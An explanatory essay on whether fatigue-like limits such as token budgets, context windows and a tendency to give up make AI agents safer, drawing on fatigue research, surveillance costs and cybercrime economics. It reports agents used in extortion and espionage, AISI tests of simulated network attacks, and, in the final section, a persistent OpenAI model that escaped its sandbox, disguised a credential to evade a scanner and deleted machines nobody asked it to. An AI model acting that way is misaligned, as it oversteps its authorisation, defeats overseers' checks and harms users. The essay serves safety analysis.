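# Do fatigue-like limits make AI agents safer?

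## Human fatigue and the limits on an AI agent's run

Fatigue-like limits end or degrade an AI agent's work because of its length or cost, regardless of what the agent is doing. An agent here is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with tools and reading the result. A run is one continuous piece of work, from the instruction until the agent stops. Runs end because the model has no room left for more text, the agent has used up its allowance of actions or money, or the model abandons the task. Most of these limits exist for technical or economic reasons. The question is whether they also keep agents from doing harm, and what happens when developers remove them so that agents can work for longer.

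Intuitions about human tiredness conflict on whether fatigue-like limits would make AI agents safer. One is that fatigue limits the harm one person can do, since even a stalker or a fraudster has to sleep, gets bored and loses concentration. The other is that fatigue is dangerous because tired people make mistakes, sometimes while driving lorries. Nikolaiev, in the blog essay *The Underrated Advantage of AI*, counts the absence of fatigue among the biggest practical advantages of machine over human intelligence. For example, an AI tutor can answer the same question for the tenth time with the same patience. By these intuitions, that advantage removes a safeguard but also makes the work safer by preventing mistakes caused by tiredness.

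### Why people stop

Psychologists disagree about what mental fatigue is. One influential theory, "ego depletion", holds that demanding work uses up some bodily resource, usually thought to be glucose. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes instead that the mental processes people use for demanding work can serve only a few tasks at once, so keeping them on one task has an opportunity cost, the value of their best other use. On this account, people feel the brain's weighing of costs and benefits as effort, and the feeling leads them to put less into the task, so their performance falls.

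*Inattention over time-on-task* restates the theory that the value of persisting with one task generally declines while the value of the alternatives rises, and that boredom signals the change. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formal model with separate roles for fatigue and boredom. Fatigue tracks the value of rest, during which the brain can replay past experience and so improve later decisions. Boredom tracks the value of exploring something else. For boredom, they borrow a formula from machine learning that gives each option a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*), where *n* is the number of trials so far and *nᵢ* is the number of times the person chose that option. The longer someone repeats one option, the larger the bonus for the others becomes. After 100 trials, an option chosen 99 times has a bonus of about 0.3,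 and an option chosen once has a bonus of about 3.

The evidence against the depletion theory is fairly strong. Agrawal and colleagues cite several meta-analyses that challenge its experimental basis. They also object that vision accounts for some of the brain's largest demands for glucose, so under this theory recognising faces should tire people more than multi-digit arithmetic does. The opportunity-cost theory has critics too. *When do we experience effort?* argues that cost-based accounts face two decisive objections. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* tries to reconcile explanations based on energy, opportunity cost and limited processing capacity, and adds that the processing units used in effortful work gradually weaken.

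If something like the opportunity-cost account is right, fatigue is an odd safeguard, because it responds to the value of doing something else and not to whether the current activity harms anyone. It therefore interrupts a nurse as readily as a burglar. It also doesn't direct people towards anything better. According to *Boredom is the root of all evil*, theorists assume that the signal leaves open how a person should change course, and that character and circumstances settle it. Agrawal and colleagues also note that on any cost-benefit account, a large enough reward should offset the decline in performance. This suggests that tiredness least restrains the people with the most to gain from carrying on.

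### Why regulators limit working hours

Transport regulators have long acted on the second intuition. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) dates the first US limits for interstate commercial drivers to 1938, when the rules allowed 12 hours of driving. According to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, truck drivers may now drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and may not drive beyond the 14th hour after starting work, even if they took breaks. They must also take a half-hour break after eight total hours of driving without one.

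According to the National Academies, the rules are meant to limit time on task and leave room for rest and sleep. It is less clear what the limit should be. The same report lists driving limits of 10 hours in the European Union, 12 in Australia and 13 in Canada. A limit can also work against its purpose. The 2003 US rules permitted a 21-hour cycle of work and rest, which pushed drivers out of step with the body's 24-hour clock. Regulators corrected this in 2011.

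Aviation followed similar reasoning. Fatigue raises the risk of pilot error, according to *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2010), a proposal from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The final rule, published under the same title in 2012, regulates the factors that tire most people. It limited flight time to eight or nine hours, depending on when the pilot's duty began, and required at least ten hours of rest beforehand, ISHN reported in *FAA issues new rules to prevent pilot fatigue*.

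The accident record supports such limits, but indirectly. US pilots reported 227 fatigue incidents related to their schedules between 1994 and 1998, about 45 a year, but investigators have rarely named pilots' schedules as a cause of accidents. Goode (2003) suggests this is because no test for fatigue exists, before or after an accident. The better evidence is that long duty periods make up a larger share of the duty periods that ended in accidents than of all the duty periods that commercial pilots work.

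These rules are evidence against the simple form of the first intuition, because no law would be needed to take tired drivers off the road if tiredness reliably stopped them before they became dangerous. The two intuitions are still compatible, since fatigue reduces the number of things a person does and also raises the chance that each one goes wrong. A limit on working hours likewise reduces how much a person does, but it ends the shift before most of the increase in that chance.

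### A protection that nobody designed

The limits of human endurance have also protected people without anyone planning it, and such a protection is easy to overlook until a machine removes it. Police surveillance is an example. In *US v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a case in which officers had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what the same surveillance would have cost by other means.

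The estimates use a rate of $50 an hour for each agent. Following a car covertly through a city takes five cars, one for each direction the suspect might turn and one to move ahead of the team. With one agent in each car and running costs of $5 an hour per car, the total is $275 an hour. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, and its subscription costs about $40 a month. The total is about $240 whether the tracker stays on for a day or four weeks. The radio beeper of the 1970s and 1980s came between these two methods, and two agents had to follow its signal from a nearby car.

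| Method | Agents needed | Cost of 1 day | Cost of 28 days | Per hour, 1 day | Per hour, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | Five, throughout | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper | Two, throughout | $2,720 | $70,760 | $113 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | Two, for two hours | $240 | $240 | $10 | $0.36 |

The estimates are rough and leave out the price of the equipment and the hours that agents spend studying the results, but the pattern is clear. The five cars cost about 28 times as much as the tracker for one day and 770 times as much for 28 days. With the old method, every additional hour added to the cost because people had to stay awake and on duty, so it discouraged long surveillance far more than short surveillance. The beeper made the work cheaper but still required people on duty for every additional hour, a requirement that the tracker removed.

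In a concurrence for four of the nine justices in *Jones*, Justice Alito argued that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance was difficult and costly, so the police rarely attempted it. He added in a footnote that an eighteenth-century constable hiding in a suspect's coach would have needed "incredible fortitude and patience". The majority decided the case on the narrower ground that the officers had physically intruded on the suspect's property, although Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority, agreed with Alito about long-term tracking.

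Bankston and Soltani connect the argument to the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea of structural privacy rights. Physical and technological barriers make some conduct expensive, which limits it as a regulation would, even without legislation. When a new technology removes such a barrier, lawmakers can replace it with a legal one. Bankston and Soltani suggest that courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as the point at which a legal barrier becomes necessary, though they admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

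The protection was incomplete even while it lasted. Alito allowed that police investigating an extraordinary offence might have tracked a suspect for four weeks by the older methods. Members of a surveillance team also take turns following the suspect so that each can rest, so an organisation with money can overcome its members' fatigue by hiring more people. The cost of all those people held the police back, and this protected ordinary suspects much more than important ones.

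### The agent loop and what ends it

An AI agent has its own running costs, which come from the way it works. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its text and enforces limits. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back, and the model chooses the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or something else stops it.

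In the usual design, the model retains nothing between calls, so it has to process the whole history again at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), the model processes 50,000 tokens on the fiftieth call and about 1.3 million over all 50 calls. Over a run of 1,000 steps, it processes about 500 million, nearly 400 times as many tokens for 20 times the steps. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, and shortening the history reduces it further, but long runs are still expensive.

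The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, also limits an agent's run. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the run in this example has no space left after 200 steps. Early harnesses often stopped there or dropped the oldest text. Many now use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. The agent then no longer sees any details the summary omits unless it looks them up again.

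Other limits come from the people who build or pay for the agent. A step budget limits the number of actions or model calls in a run. A token budget limits the number of tokens used for a task, which tracks expense more closely, since one step may involve a single line of text and another a long document. A cost cap limits the money spent per run, user or account. An agent may also start subagents, which do part of its work in their own context windows, and a budget that counts only the first agent's steps leaves theirs out.

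The last limit is the model's behaviour. Some agents give up by declaring a task impossible or handing in partial work as complete. Nikolaiev notes that models still sometimes abandon long tasks, though newer models and better management of long contexts make this less common. Persistence is the opposite tendency, to keep trying after failures and obstacles. Weak ability can also shorten useful work, when an agent keeps going but loses track of the task. Researchers express this kind of endurance as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

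All of these limits apply regardless of what the agent is doing, unlike a rule that forbids it to delete files or requires a person's approval before a payment. They differ in purpose. An incidental limit, such as the context window or the agent's tendency to give up, exists for technical or economic reasons rather than for safety. A deliberate limit is one that somebody chose to contain harm, as regulators did with drivers' hours. Budgets and caps can be either. A company may set a limit of 100 steps to stop an agent from going in circles, or because it wants a person to look at the work before the agent continues. The purpose affects how long the limit is likely to last. A developer who sees the 100 steps purely as an obstacle to finishing longer jobs will raise the limit as soon as longer runs are affordable, and has no particular reason to ask what else it was preventing.

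### A simple model of cumulative risk

A short calculation shows what a limit on length can do. Suppose that each step of a run has the same probability *p* of being a harmful act, independently of the other steps. The chance that one step is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* steps are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 5% in a run of 50 steps and about 63% in a run of 1,000. An agent that looks safe in short tests can therefore be risky in long use, even if the agent itself doesn't change. A budget of 50 steps would remove most of the longer run's risk, even if nobody knew what the harmful act might be.

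The budget doesn't change *p* or the worst thing a single step can do. If one command can destroy a company's records, the agent can issue it at step 3. The budget also limits *n* only within a run. Someone who restarts the agent 20 times, for 50 steps each time, is back at 1,000 steps and 63%. Restarting the agent works like the surveillance team's change of shift, but costs much less.

The formula understates the protection against harm that takes sustained work, as four weeks of surveillance did. If an attack requires 200 successful steps in a row, a budget of 150 steps prevents it unless the attacker can save the progress and resume. Unreliability also protects. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes all 200 in about 13% of attempts, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time does so in about 82%. Both figures are too low for real agents, which can often recover from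 a failed step. Still, the improvements that make an agent less prone to accidents also make it better able to complete a long attack for an attacker.

The model assumes that *p* is constant, which is plainly false for people and is the reason for limiting drivers' hours. An agent's *p* might rise as its context fills with old material, or fall as the agent learns its way around a system. The Hugging Face intrusion, discussed below, bears on whether it changes. If *p* stays at 0.1% for 500 steps and then jumps to 1%, the chance of at least one harmful act is 39% after 500 steps and more than 99% after 1,000. A limit at step 500 would then be much more useful than the constant model implies. If *p* falls with time, most of the danger is in the early steps, and a limit on length achieves little. Steps are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent that has misread its instructions once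 may act on the same misreading many times.

### Four questions for each case

Arithmetic of this kind cannot settle whether a particular limit made anyone safer. That depends on what happened, and four questions bring it out.

An AI agent's run can end because the context window is full, the run reaches a spending cap, or the model stops before finishing the task. These limits end runs at different points and leave different things behind.

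The reason the limit existed shows whether anyone was relying on it for safety and how easily a developer might remove it for other reasons.

A run that stopped before doing damage is weak evidence that the limit bounded any harm if the agent was doing nothing dangerous. The evidence is stronger if the harm was already under way, or if it needed more steps than the limit allowed.

If a limit was lifted or failed, and longer runs then caused harm that shorter ones had not, the limit had probably been protecting people. If the damage came in the first few seconds, the limit was irrelevant. If the damage came from stopping the agent, or from what it lost when its context ran out, the limit was one of the causes.

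## Cyberattacks, from the attacker's working hours to the token budget

Software can repeat a cyberattack at almost no cost, but much of the work around an attack has needed people to keep the servers running, answer customers, talk to victims and move the money, so human fatigue has helped limit attacks. AI agents can now do a large part of this work, which shifts the limit from the hours people are willing to work to the number of tokens the attacker can pay for.

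### Boredom in the criminal workforce

In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied the people who maintain criminal services. They held eleven interviews with people who run "booters", which knock websites or rival gamers offline for a fee. They also searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 underground forums and chat channels.

The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. They rented and configured servers, changed hosting companies whenever one banned them, and helped customers who could not get the service to work. Forum moderators had similar jobs, reading hundreds of messages by hand, often for around $20 a month. Some people liked the routine at first because they could earn money while playing video games. Over time many burned out. A member of a chat channel wrote of a network of hijacked computers, "I had a Mirai botnet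 but got bored n deleted it", and one booter provider lost all motivation after almost a year.

These departures mattered because few competent people wanted the job. A booter that lost its server manager could soon lose its reputation and its customers. Many booters also resold the capacity of larger ones, so a few resignations could disrupt much of the market. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest that the police try to make the work more boring. Each takedown of a criminal website gives its administrators another round of tedious work, even when the site reappears elsewhere.

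The study is good evidence that boredom drove people out of these jobs. It doesn't measure how many attacks their leaving prevented, and customers of a failed booter could move to a competitor. Boredom also didn't always lead people away from crime. Marcus Hutchins, who later became a security researcher, grew bored with his botnets and hosting business within a year and gave up both to work on his own malware.

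The limit was incidental, and it lasted partly because most of these operators lacked the skill to automate their chores. An agent that can administer a server supplies that skill. It would also weaken the case for making the work more boring, because dealing with the fifth takedown would take the agent no more effort than dealing with the first.

### Why scammers ration their time

Boredom is one way in which human labour limits crime, and cost is another. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) sets out a model of how an attacker chooses victims. A fraction *d* of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them pays. Each viable victim brings a net gain *G*, and each attack on anybody else wastes a cost *C*. Attacking everyone is profitable only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which is the same as

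*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If 1% of people are viable, the gain from each victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

Most attackers can do better than choosing everyone, since they have some idea of who is likely to pay. They should start with the most promising people and stop when the next group would cost more than it brings in. In the model, the stopping point depends on the quantity

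((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*).

The more an attack costs, the fewer people are worth approaching, so expensive attacks don't reach most people, including many who would have fallen for them.

Herley explains the absurd emails about West African fortunes as a way for scammers to save time. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes up a lot of the scammer's time. A story that most people find ridiculous filters out those who would have become suspicious later, so the scammer spends that time on the most gullible.

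One of Herley's examples shows how much depends on the cost. In it, the attacker scores people, and a randomly chosen viable victim scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time. The table applies the stopping rule to this example, with one viable victim per 100 people, and varies only the ratio of gain to cost.

| Gain from a victim ÷ cost of an attack | Share of all people attacked | Share of viable victims attacked |
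|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.6% | 34% |
| 90 | 18% | 80% |
| 900 | 63% | 98% |

In the first row, the cost of the attacker's time protects about two thirds of the people who would have fallen for the scam. When attacks become 100 times cheaper, the cost protects almost none of them, and most of the population faces an attack. Herley sees "little point in restraint" when attacks cost nothing, as is nearly the case for spam.

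Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. The far-fetched emails may come mostly from inexperienced scammers who copy an old format because it takes little effort, and they may rarely work. This is a reasonable doubt about why the emails mention Nigeria, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on the reason. The model does assume that attackers calculate their profits, which some, such as a bored teenager running a botnet, may not do.

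### Campaigns run by agents

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts of criminals and spies using an agent to do this work. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped break into networks, chose which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

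The second account, from November 2025, described an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed Claude at roughly 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from gathering information to breaking in. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second.

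A group that wants to attack 30 organisations at once would normally need enough skilled people to follow each of them. These attackers escaped that staffing limit because the operators needed to pay attention only at the decision points. They still had to do some checking, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public.

The cases from 2026 are larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that attackers in one of these operations took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider, and that agents did nearly all the work. Riley (2026) points out in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*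 that a single person can now attempt what used to take a government's resources.

Another group used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets such as passwords and access keys, according to *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026). At one minute per app, a person would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, and few people would finish that job at any wage. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because ordinary software could already scan large numbers of files for text that looks like a password. But an agent can also judge what it finds and act on it.

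These cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common, because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models that it detects, and it chose the most notable cases to publish. But except in one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy), the attackers used models weaker than the company's most capable classes, Mythos and Fable.

### How the token budget limits an attack

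An agent doesn't get bored, but every token it reads or writes costs money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much this cost limits attacks by running the same models on the same tasks with larger and larger token budgets.

Testers had usually kept token budgets small so that their results were affordable and easy to compare. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this made little difference with older models. Those models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and stopped making progress well before they reached the testers' limit, so a larger budget mostly made their failures more expensive.

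That changed with the models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on their own private hacking exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns and used a similar method. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In about 8% of AISI's tasks, they succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

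Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. A budget therefore still restrains attacks on hard targets, because each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last.

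A later and broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared hacking with other kinds of work. Its hacking data came from two sets of tests by AISI. In the first, ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 short exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In the second, five models attempted *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. Each model had five attempts at every task, and the testers told it only whether it had succeeded.

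All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap on the short exercises, as were three of the five on *The Last Ones*. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving early, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

Larger budgets helped much less in some other fields. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On a set of difficult medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an intrusion has succeeded. If so, removing a token limit would help attackers more than most users.

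Agents also need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the two rose together almost in proportion. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task took millions, and week-long work took billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but the trend means that a token budget restricts long attacks first, as a limited supply of working hours did. By the same token counts, the best agents can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours on a budget of 50 million.

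AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack in *The Last Ones*. No model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have kept all of them from finishing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026, when the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

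According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts. Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because nobody was defending the network and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms.

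AISI then built a harder simulation, *Zero Energy*, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These results also have limits, listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people responding to the attack, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the models went from occasional success on a weakly defended network to consistent success on a hardened one in less than eight months.

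### What an attempt costs

Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on *Zero Energy* used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. On the shorter exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Bankston and Soltani used a labour rate of $50 an hour for surveillance agents, which is probably too low for a skilled intruder. At that rate, $168 buys about three hours and 20 minutes of work, so an expert would have to break into *Zero Energy* in that time to be as cheap as GPT-6.2 Astra.

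AISI estimates that *The Last Ones* would take a person 20 hours, which would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost about $2.30 per million, so an attempt that used the whole budget of 100 million tokens would cost about $230. Because failed attempts also cost money, the useful figure is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

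| Who carries out *The Last Ones* | Assumed success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, 20 hours at $50 | 100% | $1,000 |
| Agent, at Mythos Preview's first success rate | 30% | $767 |
| Agent, at the newer version's success rate | 60% | $383 |

These figures are rough because they combine one model's success rate with another's price and rest on the assumptions that every attempt uses its full budget and that the human expert never fails. Still, the agent's price advantage seems to have been modest at first, and it may be even smaller for the longest tasks. At $2.30 per million, a billion tokens cost $2,300, while a 40-hour week at $50 an hour costs $2,000.

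Skilled intruders are also scarce, and they can refuse the job, get bored with it or report their employer. An attacker who wants 50 attempts at once can buy 50 times as many tokens, but would struggle to recruit 50 experts. The price of a given attack is falling, as the difference between the two Astra models shows.

Under Herley's formula, cheaper attempts make it profitable to pursue smaller payments. Suppose one company in 100 will pay after an attack. If each attempt costs $1,000, attacking every company is profitable only if each payment brings in more than $99,000. If each attempt costs $168, the threshold is about $16,600. Companies whose payments would fall between these thresholds used to be safe because they were not worth an expert's time, but agents could make them worth hacking.

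### Who sets the limit

In AISI's tests, the token budget limited the harm. The agents stopped partway through the attack, and many got further with more tokens. But AISI set those budgets. A criminal who runs an agent chooses both the target and the budget, and will raise the budget whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. The budget then protects people only to the extent that the attacker has little money or the target is worth little. OpenAI has since warned defenders against assuming that attackers have human limits of attention.

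A provider's limit is different because the attacker can't simply raise it, but its effect depends on what it limits. If a provider allowed each account 10 million tokens a day, a run of 73 million tokens would take eight days instead of 15 hours, giving defenders more time to notice it. The limit wouldn't prevent the attack if the agent could save its progress each night, or if the attacker opened eight accounts. It would also interrupt any programmer whose legitimate work needed more than 10 million tokens a day.

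Providers can do better than that because they can see what an agent is doing. In the espionage case, Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. In the 2026 cases, it also disrupted the activity and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies. Such bans are not fatigue-like limits, and they can stop an attacker who is willing to pay for more tokens. But they tend to come late. Anthropic ended the extortion campaign after the criminal had reached 17 organisations.

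AISI had switched the safeguards off, so its results on *Zero Energy* show what a model can do if the safeguards fail or someone removes them. The results provide little evidence of how well such measures work.

A provider's limits are easy to remove when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no account to ban and can't recall the model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, whose weights became public in November 2026, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulations. Neither completed AISI's hardest simulation. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. On that estimate, a provider's limits can delay wide use of a new capability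 by about half a year, after which an attacker needs only enough hardware and electricity.

### Tireless defenders

Defenders can use the same agents, and they can examine their own systems openly, for as long as they like, and fix what they find. When AISI tested one of its own computing environments, a frontier model found a chain of weaknesses that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. AISI has since corrected the misconfiguration behind the attack.

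When AISI used models to analyse source code, the setup was easy, but the models produced so many reports that its most experienced engineers had to judge which ones were important. This method ended up using the most human time.

Attackers also have to check what their agents tell them, since agents in the espionage campaign reported false passwords. But they can often check a password by trying it, and they need only one route that works. A defender has to decide which of many reported weaknesses are real, then fix those without breaking anything else. When both sides have tireless agents, an attacker with a large token budget can keep going until the defender's engineers get tired.

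## OpenAI's long-running model that kept trying where earlier ones gave up

The criminals and spies who used Claude wanted their agents to keep going, but persistence can also cause trouble during ordinary work, when the user means no harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models hit a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment that separates an agent from other systems.

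The model had lost the tendency to give up. That limit was incidental, and OpenAI had good reason to want it gone because it made models less useful. In May 2026 the same model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. A rescaled grid does slightly better, giving *n* to the power 1 + *C* / log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The fraction in that exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced that, for infinitely many values of *n*, its model had found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

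The model was a general-purpose one, so OpenAI's staff could also use it for other work, and some of that work came with restrictions.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI used it as an internal test and told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a way past the restriction and published its method as entry #287.

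Earlier models never found a way out and gave up on that part of the task. This suggests they were also trying to post on GitHub. If so, they were already following the wrong instruction, and giving up kept the mistake from having any effect.

The harm was small, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. The company quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. One of those submissions came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

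In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that this was to get around the scanner.

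### Why giving up protected people

A flawed restriction can still work if the agent stops at the first refusal. Suppose a sandbox has a weakness that each attempt has a 1% chance of finding. An agent that gives up after three attempts gets out about 3% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts gets out about 87% of the time. The sandbox's owner would probably notice the weakness only in the second case. Persistence would make no difference if the sandbox had no weakness. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a real agent can learn from each failure, which makes persistence more dangerous than they imply.

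Agents that gave up also tended to stop at a useful point, because they stopped at obstacles, and some obstacles are prohibitions. A step budget ends a run after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent happens to be. An agent that gave up didn't need to know whether an obstacle was a prohibition, because it handed the problem back to a person who could find out. The drawback was that it also stopped at broken tools and missing files.

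OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of that model family, describes a case without this pause. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. An agent that gave up easily would have reported that the machines were missing.

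Sol took these serious unrequested actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the reason, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions urge the model to persist. The rates are low, with the highest in the company's chart at about a quarter of one percent of coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a week should expect about 25 such actions.

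However, OpenAI oversimplifies when it describes earlier models as simply stopping. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests attempted it, where cheating meant any action outside the scope of the task. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no clear rise from one model to the next. Many shortcuts take only a step or two, so a tendency to give up doesn't prevent them. It did protect people from violations that took many attempts, such as spending an hour looking for a way out of a sandbox.

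### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the model before staff began using it, but its tests didn't capture this behaviour. A test that ended after ten minutes would have recorded the NanoGPT agent as still inside its sandbox, just like an agent that respected the restriction. OpenAI concludes that test runs should be as long as those in real use.

The company's controls had a related weakness, because they checked one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. In the case of the disguised credential, each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

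Persistence also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. A new monitor reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the agent has done during long runs.

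To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out, so its low rating was partly due to luck.

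OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the company published no counts and the model doesn't always repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay.

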